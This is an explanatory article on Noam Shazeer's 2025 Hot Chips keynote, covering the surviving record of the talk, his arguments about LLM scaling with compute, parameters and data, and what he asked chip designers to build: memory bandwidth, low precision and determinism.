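# Noam Shazeer's 2025 Hot Chips keynote on the next phase of AI

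## What was the talk, and what record of it survives?

Noam Shazeer gave a keynote titled "Predictions for the Next Phase of AI" on 25 August 2025 at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on processor design at Stanford University. He was then a vice president of engineering at Google and co-lead of its Gemini models. Shazeer, who designs AI models, told the chip designers that large language models, the technology behind Gemini and ChatGPT, improve with more of every resource they use, and he listed ways hardware could help. During questions he reportedly added that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, could arrive even if chips stopped improving.

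The Hot Chips (2025) programme lists Shazeer's talk as the first of two keynotes, on Monday from 2:15 to 3:15 pm, chaired by Cliff Young of the programme committee. The morning sessions covered general-purpose processors and security hardware. AMD and Nvidia presented their graphics chips straight after Shazeer, and on Tuesday two Google speakers presented Ironwood, a new model of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the AI chip that Google designs. The chip company Marvell's notice for the event, *Hot Chips 2025*, says that chip designers, computer architects, system engineers, press and analysts usually attend. More than 2,000 people attended in person or online, according to *Hot Chips 2025 Closing Remarks* by the two conference chairs, van de Waerdt and Yang (2025).

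### What the audience already knew

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, usually a word or part of one. Shazeer (2025), in *Hot Chips Keynote*, describes the task on his slides as "Produce a probability distribution on next token". Given the words "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a high one to "Paris". The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating these steps can produce an answer of any length. Two models from 2018 shown in the slides wrote whole encyclopedia entries from only the title "Abraham Lincoln".

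The network is a very long calculation, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The adjustable numbers in those tables are called parameters, and training sets them. The computer runs the network on text where the next token is already known, checks how much probability the network gave that token, and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, and it doesn't change the parameters.

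Training and inference use hardware differently. *What Do LLMs Want from Hardware*, a trade-press column in Semiconductor Engineering that starts from one of Shazeer's slides, explains that training can occupy thousands of GPUs (graphics processors, the most common AI chips), often in several data centres, and that the others sit idle until the last one has finished. Inference needs fewer chips per model, and a data centre runs many models at a time.

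As a rule of thumb, a model needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token it processes. A model with 5 billion parameters, the size of the larger of the two Lincoln writers, therefore takes about 10 billion operations per token. Training costs around three times as much per token, since working out the nudges takes more arithmetic than the prediction did. Engineers count such sums in PFLOPs. One PFLOP is a quadrillion (10^15) operations, so a chip that manages one PFLOP per second could in principle push 100,000 tokens a second through that model. (Trade writers, Semiconductor Engineering among them, often use the same abbreviation for the speed as for the quantity.)

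### Shazeer's work

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and, according to his slide, "got hooked" on language modelling in 2015. Two pieces of work from the next two years largely explain why a chip conference would invite him.

The first was the sparsely gated mixture of experts, from 2016. Such a network contains many blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small selector sends each token through only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters while the arithmetic per token stays about the same, so the rule of thumb above no longer holds. A year later, Shazeer and seven co-authors published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's generative AI. In a transformer language model, each token can draw directly on any token before it, whereas earlier language networks typically read a sentence in order and carried everything forward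 in a running summary.

Shazeer credits both designs with the same advantage, "Runs at MatMul Speed". MatMul is matrix multiplication, the operation that AI chips perform fastest. A model that spends its time on other operations leaves most of the chip idle. Both designs owe part of their success to how well they fit the hardware, so Shazeer, who invented them, had practical reasons to care what the people in the hall would build next.

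His slide on the years after 2018 lists work on cheaper inference, including multiquery attention, which cuts the amount of stored data a chip must fetch for each new token, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. It also lists the Google chatbots Meena and LaMDA. According to the hardware site ServeTheHome's *Thank You For the Supercomputers*, he left Google after it refused to release a chatbot he had built. In 2021 he co-founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. Google brought him back in 2024 with a team of his researchers, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and made him a co-lead of Gemini.

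On 17 June 2026, less than ten months after the keynote, Shazeer announced that he was moving again, this time to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dey and Cai (2026) reported the news for Reuters in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, welcomed him as head of architecture research in a post that Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) quotes in Chinese. The job concerns model architecture, and Chang (2026), in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*, describes it as research into model-building methods.

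The move matters for reading the talk only because Shazeer was not speaking for OpenAI in August 2025. He was then an executive of a company that makes both language models and the chips to run them.

### The slides

The talk has 45 slides, and Shazeer's agenda divides the hour into four parts. In the first, "What LLMs Want", five slides build a list of things that make a language model better, including computation, parameters and training examples. The second, "My LLM Journey: 2015-2025", takes up most of the rest. It runs from his conversion to language modelling through the mixture of experts and the transformer to the supercomputers of 2018, then breaks off for a long flashback. The third, "What LLMs Want from Hardware", builds another list in five steps, covering more arithmetic for the money, more and faster memory, faster networks, and two remarks about the arithmetic itself. The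 fourth part was for questions. The talk opens and closes with "Thank you for the supercomputers!"

Oddly, nearly half of the deck, slides 14 to 34, replays a talk from 2018. These slides open with the two Lincoln articles, then attribute the small size of language models at the time to small training sets and slow computers, with a short calculation of how large a computer the job required. A fairly long tutorial follows on Mesh-TensorFlow, a system for splitting one model across many processors. Slide 35 reads "Flash-forward to 2025", and slide 36 reads "I Told You So".

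The talk has "Predictions" in its title, but much of it is about a seven-year-old prediction. No slide gives a dated forecast, and the word "prediction" does not appear in the deck, whose title slide says only "Hot Chips Keynote". The closest thing to a forecast is the heading over both lists, "Logarithmic? gains from each of" (the question mark is Shazeer's). A gain is logarithmic if each doubling of a resource adds about the same improvement. The heading is a claim about how much additional resources would help, whenever they come.

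### The other accounts

The slides are the best source for what Shazeer argued, because he wrote them and they are the official published version. dblp's *37th Hot Chips Symposium 2025* (2025), an index of computer science publications, lists the keynote at pages 1 to 45 of the conference proceedings. But many of the slides contain only a heading and a few nouns. For instance, "AI Complete" is one of his four reasons for calling language modelling the "Best Problem Ever". It presumably means that a perfect solution would require solving all of AI, but the slide gives no argument for this.

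The next source is an article on ServeTheHome, whose writer rewatched the keynote more than a week after the event and reports several remarks that aren't on the slides. Shazeer recalled that training a model on 32 GPUs was a big deal in 2015; ten years later, the figure could be hundreds of thousands. He also said that Google engineers used to run their experiments on a thousand ordinary processors, which slowed down when they switched to other work such as crawling the web, until the company built machines solely for AI in 2018. That history explains why the deck begins and ends with thanks. The article covers only selected highlights and omits the questions.

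Two other pieces add little to the record. Semiconductor Engineering reproduces the hardware slide and then turns to the market for AI equipment. Its one sentence on Shazeer's career describes him as having worked on LLMs for a decade "since inventing the transformer model in 2017", but 2017 was eight years before the talk. *Hot Chips 2025*, by the investor who writes as Irrational Analysis (2025), covers many of the chip presentations closely but dismisses both keynotes without describing either.

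The questions are harder to establish, and they matter because the remark about AGI comes from them. In *Hot Chips 2025 Opening Remarks*, van de Waerdt and Yang (2025) told questioners in the hall to use the aisle microphones and those online to type into Slack, a messaging service. Registered attendees could watch the recordings immediately, and the chairs promised them to everybody "around December". The Slack messages were to stay online for about 90 days, so the typed questions would have disappeared by the end of November. The conference's video page, Hot Chips' *Livestream* (2025), has a player and a playlist but no transcript, and no transcript of the keynote has turned up elsewhere. The accounts of Shazeer's answers are therefore secondhand, though often good, and each needs the name of the person who reported it.

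The fullest report of Shazeer's answers is a translated Chinese article on the technology news site 36Kr. If his English was translated into Chinese and then back, the article may well preserve the meaning of an answer, but its exact wording is unreliable.

There is a partial check. Someone who attended the conference put notes on a personal website under the plain title *Hot Chips*, and these match the 36Kr article on four points:

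- the total memory bandwidth across many chips (how much data per second they can move between memory and arithmetic units) limits how fast a model can answer;
- numbers of few bits are often good enough for inference;
- extra bits in the accumulator, the part of a chip that holds a running sum, can deal with sums that grow too large;
- progress towards AGI looks possible without new hardware.

The third is such a small technical point that two listeners are unlikely to have come up with it independently. One writer may have copied the other, though nothing in the notes suggests this. Otherwise, someone at the conference said it, and 36Kr identifies the speaker as Shazeer.

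The notes alone are much weaker evidence. They cover the whole conference in a few paragraphs, attribute none of these points to a named speaker, and mix what the blogger heard with the blogger's own thoughts. One sentence is a prediction that most further growth in capability will come from post-training, the tuning of a model after its main training run. This bears on the next phase of AI and may be Shazeer's view, but it could equally be another speaker's or the blogger's. The notes also wrongly credit Google with popularising water cooling in the 1980s, a decade before the company existed.

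The technology site Mashdigi also covered the talk, but it put the price of Shazeer's return to Google at $27 billion, ten times the reported figure. An error that large makes its quotations from the talk too unreliable to use.

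## Why did Shazeer expect language models to keep gaining from more computing?

Shazeer began his argument with a slide headed "Best Problem Ever", which listed four reasons for working on language modelling. The first was that text is "Distilled Abstract Thought", and he wrote that a picture is only worth a thousand words. A thousand words take up a few kilobytes, while a photograph often takes up several megabytes. The second and third reasons were that the problem can be stated in one line and that training data is abundant. The fourth was "AI Complete", which he had explained six months earlier in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Patel's podcast interview with him and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Shazeer said then that if a system does a great job of predicting text, "you can pretty much do anything".

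The idea is that the right next word can depend on almost anything. Finishing a worked sum takes arithmetic, for example, and finishing a legal opinion takes some knowledge of law. A language model therefore almost always has room to improve, and a larger one can use its extra capacity. That still leaves open how much a given amount of extra computing would improve the model.

### What LLMs want

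Shazeer's list of things that improve a language model has seven items:

- Computation is the number of multiplications and additions the network performs.
- Parameters hold what the network has learned, and in the interview Shazeer guessed that a model can memorise roughly one fact per parameter.
- Depth is the number of layers, or rounds of calculation, that each token passes through in turn.
- Nonlinearities (he put a question mark after this one) are simple operations between the matrix multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, without which a stack of layers would collapse into a single multiplication.
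- Information flow is how easily a calculation can use results from other tokens in the text ("sequence-wise") or from other layers ("depthwise").
- Training examples are the pieces of text the network practises on, presumably counting repeats.
- Unique training examples are the same pieces without the repeats.

His two best-known designs each supply one of these items efficiently. He summed up the mixture of experts as "More Parameters" and "Not more computation", and he credited self-attention, the transformer's direct links between tokens, with improving the flow of information across a sequence. Both designs are widely used, and Dean said in the interview that Gemini 1.5 Pro is a mixture of experts. Extra experts may help less as models grow, however. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found this pattern,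 but notes that the work kept the amount of training text fixed and so may have understated the benefit.

The evidence for gains from depth is weaker. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers of many shapes and found that shape hardly mattered when the number of parameters was fixed. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the prediction error of one with 48 narrower layers. Their largest models had only 1.5 billion parameters and were tested on predicting web text, so depth could matter more for long chains of reasoning. But nothing in their results suggests that doubling depth alone brings much.

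### The question mark after "Logarithmic"

If the gains are logarithmic, as the heading over the list tentatively suggests, each doubling of the resource brings the same improvement. Ten such improvements would take about a thousand times the resource, and twenty would take about a million times. Improving by the same amount every year would mean multiplying the resource every year, because adding a fixed number of chips each year would bring smaller and smaller gains.

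Shazeer didn't name the quantity that gains, and the shape of the curve depends on it. Researchers usually measure the loss. They take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative of its natural logarithm, and average this over a long text. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss L follows a power law in the number of training operations C, provided the model and its training text are large enough to use them well:

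L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Doubling C cuts the loss by about 3.4%, since 2^(−0.05) is 0.966. A tenfold increase cuts it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take twenty doublings, a millionfold increase in C.

If loss falls logarithmically with computing, every doubling subtracts the same amount. Under a power law, every doubling removes the same percentage of the remaining loss, so the reductions get smaller. Starting from a loss of 3, the first doubling under the power law removes about 0.10. After ten doublings the loss is 2.12, and the next doubling removes only 0.07. The two curves are nearly indistinguishable over a handful of doublings, which may be all Shazeer was acknowledging with his question mark. Over many doublings, a logarithm can't describe loss because it would eventually take the loss below zero.

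A model's loss cannot reach zero, since no reader can predict every word a writer will choose. Newer formulas therefore add a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, uses L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the floor, and treats the formula as a local fit whose slope varies between experiments. Still, the slopes agree surprisingly well. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found exponents near 0.05 in nearly all studies that left out the floor. The paper also describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of computer code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, the kind of prediction a company can use to plan an expensive training run.

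The words "each of" in Shazeer's heading are harder to defend. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish if either the parameters or the training text stay fixed while the other grows. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted shows why:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the floor on the loss, and the other letters are constants. Increasing N alone shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the third unchanged, so the gains are dependable only when parameters and training data grow together.

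### The calculation from 2018

In the slides that revisit his 2018 talk, Shazeer asked why language models were so small and answered, "Something is wrong with you." One reason he gave was "Your computer is too slow", which he supported with a calculation.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for a prediction. Shazeer added that a larger model needs "more training to fill brain". If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the computation grows with the square of the model's size, so a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as many operations to train.

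Shazeer estimated the computing needed to train models of two sizes. Training a model with a billion parameters on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^18 operations. Spread over a day, that is about 7 × 10^13 a second, which he rounded up to 10^14, the speed of one TPUv2. Anybody could rent one for $1.35 an hour, so the job would cost about $32. A hundred billion parameters and a hundred billion tokens take ten thousand times as many operations, 6 × 10^22. Finishing in a week would require 10^17 operations a second, equivalent to a thousand TPUv2s, and his next slide proposed building a supercomputer. At the same hourly price, the job would cost about $227,000, assuming a thousand chips could share one model efficiently, which was itself a hard problem.

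Shazeer's evidence that more computing would be worthwhile was a pair of encyclopedia entries on Abraham Lincoln generated by two language models. Both had trained on Wikipedia without its Lincoln article. The smaller model, with 33 million parameters, described "an American voodoo activist and former alcoholic" who published an essay called "Crypt of the Dark" and taught at the University of Michigan. The larger model, with 5 billion parameters, about 150 times as many, correctly described a lawyer and politician who served in the Illinois legislature and as president from March 1861 until his assassination in April 1865. Its entry also had errors: it listed him as the 19th president instead of the 16th, gave his birthplace as Newark, New Jersey, and dated his death a month before the assassination.

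The smaller model reproduced the grammar of an encyclopedia, and the larger one also got much of the biography right. This is only anecdotal evidence, because Shazeer described the samples as "Mildly cherry-picked" and the slides don't give the amount of training behind each, so the difference may not be due to parameters alone. But the samples show, as a loss curve can't, that a modest-looking improvement in prediction can be the difference between nonsense and a mostly recognisable account of someone's life.

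### Was he right to say "I Told You So"?

An early test of Shazeer's expectation came in 2020, when OpenAI built GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and trained it on 300 billion tokens. That works out to about 3 × 10^23 operations, five times Shazeer's larger figure. The training would have taken a little over five weeks on his imagined machine.

Shazeer also assumed in 2018 that parameters and training tokens should grow equally, and DeepMind research eventually supported him. Kaplan and colleagues later recommended using a tenfold increase in computing mostly to enlarge the model, making it 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links that advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, then trained more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow equally. They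 attributed the earlier result partly to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one schedule for shrinking the size of the training adjustments, whatever the length of the run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

To check, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and beat it on a wide range of tests.

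However, Shazeer allowed far too little text, only one token per parameter compared with Chinchilla's twenty. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the twenty-to-one ratio stays nearly constant at every scale because the exponents α and β in the loss formula are almost equal. At that ratio, his hundred-billion-parameter model would have needed 2 trillion tokens and twenty times the computing. The computing he originally assumed would have suited a model of about 22 billion parameters.

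| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer's small case, 2018 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 | 6 × 10^18 |
| Shazeer's large case, 2018 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 6 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 6 × 10^23 |

Training runs have since used far more computing than any of these. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is more than 8,000 times as many as Shazeer's supercomputer job, and his 2018 machine would have needed about 160 years to perform them. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, and newer models may well have used more. Developers often publish too little for a direct estimate, so Epoch AI has sometimes had to infer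 how much computing a language model's training used from the model's test scores.

"I Told You So" is fair as a claim about direction and rough scale. In the 2018 slides, Shazeer didn't predict how useful the resulting models would be, or that training would use thousands of times as much computation as his supercomputer could do in a week.

His recollection that training went from 32 GPUs in 2015 to hundreds of thousands also fits the record. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, two months before the keynote. These figures cover whole sites, which may not devote every chip to one model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 1.5 million for the largest in November 2026. It also finds that the computation used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

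Computing doubled thirteen times between the 2018 figure and Grok 4. Under the simple power law with an exponent of 0.05, that increase would cut the loss by only about 36%.

### How much computing would people buy?

Shazeer discussed future demand for computing in the February interview, though the keynote slides contain no forecast of it. Patel had asked how much computing the world would use for inference in 2030. Dean answered first, in factors of ten. He said each request could take 50 to 1,000 times as much computing, many more people would use AI, and models would grow. He gave no total, but the factors multiply to roughly 100,000 to a million.

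Shazeer gave no number either, saying that "more is always going to be better". He reasoned from what people would pay, supposing that everybody has an AI assistant and that each doubling of spending on computing makes it "like 5, 10 IQ points smarter". He asked whether you would rather pay $10 a day or $20 for a smarter one. He expected artificial engineers to raise world output a hundredfold and robots to build the data centres. After mentioning the power output of the sun, he guessed that the computing used per person would be "astronomical". Dean wasn't sure he agreed completely.

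Shazeer's IQ remark applies the same logarithmic claim to spending. Going from $10 a day to $80 would buy 15 to 30 points, though he offered those figures loosely and no measurement supports them. The argument also assumes that a little more intelligence is worth a lot more money. If an assistant's value rose only in proportion to its IQ, buyers would stop doubling their spending fairly soon. Shazeer made the assumption about value openly, imagining an assistant that makes a very productive engineer ten times as productive, or far more.

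Language models have so far kept gaining from more computing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would grow 100,000-fold in five years, the low end of Dean's range, while capacity would grow only about 450-fold. The comparison is rough because Dean was talking about computation, not tokens, and Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain.

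According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Better use of chips offsets part of this slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will rise from $770 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion in 2027.

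### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns could hardly have surprised Shazeer, since a logarithmic gain means that each extra chip adds less than the one before. One reader commenting under ServeTheHome's article suspected that "More is Better folk would be surprised at the diminishing returns". The more useful questions are whether each doubling of computing still brings its usual improvement, and whether anybody can keep paying for doublings.

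In 2025 there were grounds to doubt the first point. OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5, released that February, disappointed many people. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. Earlier GPT releases had each been about a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 broke that pattern in the summer; keeping to it would have taken about 10^27 operations. The article interprets this as a pause in the scaling of initial training, not its end.

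Google's Gemini 3 then improved sharply in November 2025. The investor Tunguz reports that Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited better training, both in the main run and in later tuning, and saw "no walls in sight", though Vinyals was describing his employer's product. Better training can mean better methods rather than more computing, and Dean had said in the interview that methods contribute at least as much as hardware and scale from one Gemini generation to the next. Gemini 3 is therefore good evidence against a general stall but weaker evidence for Shazeer's curve. The broader record fits the curve better. Epoch AI's capability index has risen in a straight line since September 2024 while training computation grew exponentially, though new reasoning methods also contributed to the rise.

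Continuing the doublings in computing looks like the harder part. Under a logarithmic law, the yearly gain from computing would fall by more than two fifths if growth in training computation slowed from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip capacity is growing. The leading labs can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

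The supply of text is a separate limit, and Shazeer's last list item, "Unique Training Examples", refers to it. In 2018 he noted that trillions of words were available for a model that needed a tenth of a trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 40 trillion tokens. Dean spoke in early 2025 of training on "tens of trillions". Since the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of the computing, another hundredfold increase in computing, roughly three years at the recent pace, would raise the requirement to 400 trillion. Developers can train on the same text several times, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models that never ran out of new text, so it doesn't show how much repetition helps. Once D stops growing, the third term in their formula stops shrinking, even if a company buys more chips.

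More computing can still help a trained model, which needs no new text to work longer on a question. In the February interview, Shazeer expected an "explosion" from this because running a model is so cheap. At a trillion operations per token and 10^−18 dollars per operation, a dollar buys a million tokens of model output, while a dollar spent on a paperback buys about 10,000. A model could therefore become a hundred times more expensive to run and still cost no more per token than a paperback. Dean said that Google's experiments already gave better answers with ten times the computing, though he wanted a bigger improvement from that increase.

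## What did he ask chip designers to build?

The final version of Shazeer's hardware slide has six entries. The tentative heading about logarithmic gains covers the first four, and the last two are comments on how chips should do arithmetic:

- PFLOPs
- memory capacity
- memory bandwidth
- network bandwidth, or how fast chips can send data to one another
- low precision (numbers of few bits), which is "often OK"
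- determinism, or getting exactly the same result whenever the same program runs on the same input, which is "REALLY nice to have"

Shazeer wanted the memory and network improvements at "all levels of hierarchy". For memory, ServeTheHome takes this to mean the small, very fast memory on the chip, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it, and ordinary server memory. HBM costs about ten times as much per bit as ordinary memory, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so designers can't use it for everything. Networks also have levels, running within a rack, across a data centre and between data centres.

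The slide has no separate entries for training and inference. The differences described here come from Shazeer's older papers, chip specifications and simple arithmetic.

### Arithmetic and memory capacity

The first version of the list had one line, "PFLOPs /$". Shazeer dropped the dollar sign when he added the memory entries, but price still matters, because a company with a fixed budget gains about as much from chips at half the price as from chips twice as fast.

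Extra arithmetic capacity helps training most directly. The training text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each parameter many times after fetching it from memory. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, so faster units shorten the training run.

Training also needs far more memory per parameter. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) trained a small language model with a 16-bit working copy of each parameter and a more exact 32-bit copy. It also kept two running averages that guide the adjustments and a running sum of the adjustments, all in 32 bits. That comes to 18 bytes per parameter, or 1.8 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters.

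Google's Ironwood TPU has 192 GB of HBM per chip (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, *Ironwood*, 2025), so this training data alone would fill about nine chips. For inference at 8 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 100 GB, about half of one chip's memory.

### Splitting one model across many chips

A model that doesn't fit on one chip has to run on several, and they must exchange results as they work. Shazeer explained how in his Mesh-TensorFlow tutorial, using a small network with two tables of parameters, W and V:

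H = Relu(XW), Y = HV

X holds the input, with one row for each token. Relu replaces negative numbers with zero. H is the intermediate result, and Y is the output.

With data parallelism on two TPUs, each TPU holds a full copy of W and V but only half the rows of X, and can compute its half of Y alone. In training, each TPU calculates adjustments to the parameters from its own tokens, and the two must add their adjustments together after every step to keep their copies of the model identical. Inference doesn't require this exchange. The drawback of data parallelism is that every chip needs enough memory for the whole model.

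With model parallelism, each TPU holds all of X but only half the columns of W and the matching half of the rows of V. Suppose that H for one token is (3, 2) and V is a single column containing 4 and 5. Then HV is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22. The first TPU has only the 3 and the 4, so it gets 12, and the second gets 10. To get 22, they must add their partial results over the network, an operation called an allreduce. Both training and inference need this exchange.

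How the tables are split also affects when the TPUs must exchange results. One version in Shazeer's slides splits W by rows, so each TPU has only a partial sum for every entry in H. The TPUs have to combine these sums before applying Relu. If the sums are 5 and −3, Relu should receive 2. Applying Relu to each partial sum first would give 5 + 0 = 5.

*Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) gives the amount of data each method moves. In one training step, data parallelism requires each chip to sum as many values as the network has parameters. With model parallelism, the number of values depends on the number of tokens instead, and it is smaller than with data parallelism when a step has fewer tokens than H has columns. Both methods become inefficient if engineers divide the work too finely, because each chip then has little to calculate between exchanges.

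If the methods are combined on a grid of chips, quadrupling the number of chips requires only doubling the tokens per step and the width of the hidden layer to stay equally efficient. Shazeer's slides extend the grid to three dimensions.

The method worked in practice. Shazeer and colleagues trained a 4.9-billion-parameter model in 13 hours on 512 TPUv2 cores, and their largest models ran at over half the hardware's peak speed. Those 512 cores equal 64 of the machines in Shazeer's 2018 calculation, and each machine ran at close to the speed he had assumed. Training can still spend 30% of its running time transferring data, according to XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8*.

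### How fast can a model answer?

Inference has a different bottleneck. To produce each token, the chips must read from memory all the parameters that the token uses, which is why Shazeer reportedly answered that speed depends on the total memory bandwidth of a group of chips.

A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, has to read 100 GB at every step. An Ironwood chip can read 7.3 terabytes a second, so it can run at most 73 steps a second. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the parameters, they can read in parallel, raising the limit to 584 steps a second before network delays. Storing the parameters in 4 bits halves the data read per step and doubles the limits to 146 and 1,168.

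The arithmetic units would be nearly idle at these speeds. Each token takes about 200 billion operations, so Ironwood's 4.6 PFLOPs per second would be enough for 23,000 tokens a second. Companies use the spare capacity by processing many conversations together, since the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. About 300 conversations would keep both the memory and the arithmetic units of one Ironwood busy. This makes tokens cheaper, but no single user gets more than 73 a second. It also works less well for a mixture of experts, because different conversations use different experts and the chip has to read more parameters.

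Each conversation adds to the data a chip must read from memory, because a transformer stores data called keys and values for every earlier token and reads it to generate each new one. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, measured the slowdown on a small translation model. Training took 13.2 microseconds per token and generation took 46, even though training requires about three times as much arithmetic.

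His remedy was multiquery attention. A transformer normally has several attention "heads", which look up earlier text in different ways, each with its own keys and values. Shazeer made all eight heads share one set, so the model had an eighth as many keys and values to store and read. Generation time fell to 3.8 microseconds per token. The model's predictions became slightly worse, but translation quality hardly changed.

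*GQA* (2023), a later paper on attention, points out that speculative decoding also eases the bandwidth limit, because the large model can check several tokens drafted by a small model each time it reads its parameters. If the large model accepted four tokens per check on average, 73 steps a second would yield 292 tokens a second, before accounting for the time the small model takes.

### Low precision

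Using fewer bits saves memory, bandwidth and arithmetic, but sums can then grow too large for the format. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127. If a chip adds 1 to 127 and lets the number wrap around, the result is −128. If it clips the sum instead, the result is 127, which is off by only 1.

According to the 36Kr article, Shazeer recommended either using a wider accumulator for the running sum or clipping the sum, but never letting it wrap around. The attendee's notes in *Hot Chips* mention only the wider accumulator.

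Nvidia's chips already follow the first part of this advice. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), which Nvidia published a month after the keynote, describes training with 4-bit numbers that can take only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, which maps the block's largest number to 6 and so avoids most clipping. The chip multiplies the 4-bit numbers but adds the products in 32 bits.

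Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model scored about three points lower on coding, which Nvidia suspects was noise in the tests.

The qualifier "often" was justified, because training failed when Nvidia used 4 bits in every linear layer, the layers that do most of the matrix multiplication. Nvidia kept about 15% of the network in higher precision, mostly in layers near the end. It also rounded some numbers up or down at random so that rounding errors would tend to cancel out.

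In 2026 Nvidia used the method on a much larger model, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that switching to 16 bits at three points in the training changed the loss by less than 0.4% on average. Those comparison runs covered only 74 billion tokens each, so they can't show how a full 16-bit run would have turned out. For a sister model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia tried switching to 8 bits late in training, which improved the loss but not the test scores.

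According to the 36Kr article, Shazeer's comment on low precision was about inference, so these results go further than he did. The time savings can be modest, though. Nvidia's recent chips multiply 4-bit numbers four to six times as fast as 16-bit ones, but *Dory1.0-4B* trained only about 20% faster overall. That is roughly the gain to expect if the faster multiplication applied to only a fifth of the original running time.

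### Determinism

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 leaves 10^20, because the 0.1 is too small to register. The order of additions can therefore change the result:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when chips combine partial results. Splitting a sum eight ways may give a slightly different total from splitting it four ways, and if chips add their results in whatever order they finish, the total can change from one run to the next.

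Engineers want determinism because a mistake is hard to find if they can't reproduce it. It also helps them catch faulty hardware, because if a deterministic program gives two different answers on the same input, something is broken. Ironwood has features to deal with silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without raising an error.

Shazeer reportedly said that only about a tenfold speed-up would persuade him to give up reproducibility. That is a high threshold, since Google advertises at most 2.7 times better training performance per dollar for its next generation of TPUs.

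AI systems often lose reproducibility for much less. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times. The model was set to always choose the most probable token, so every answer should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

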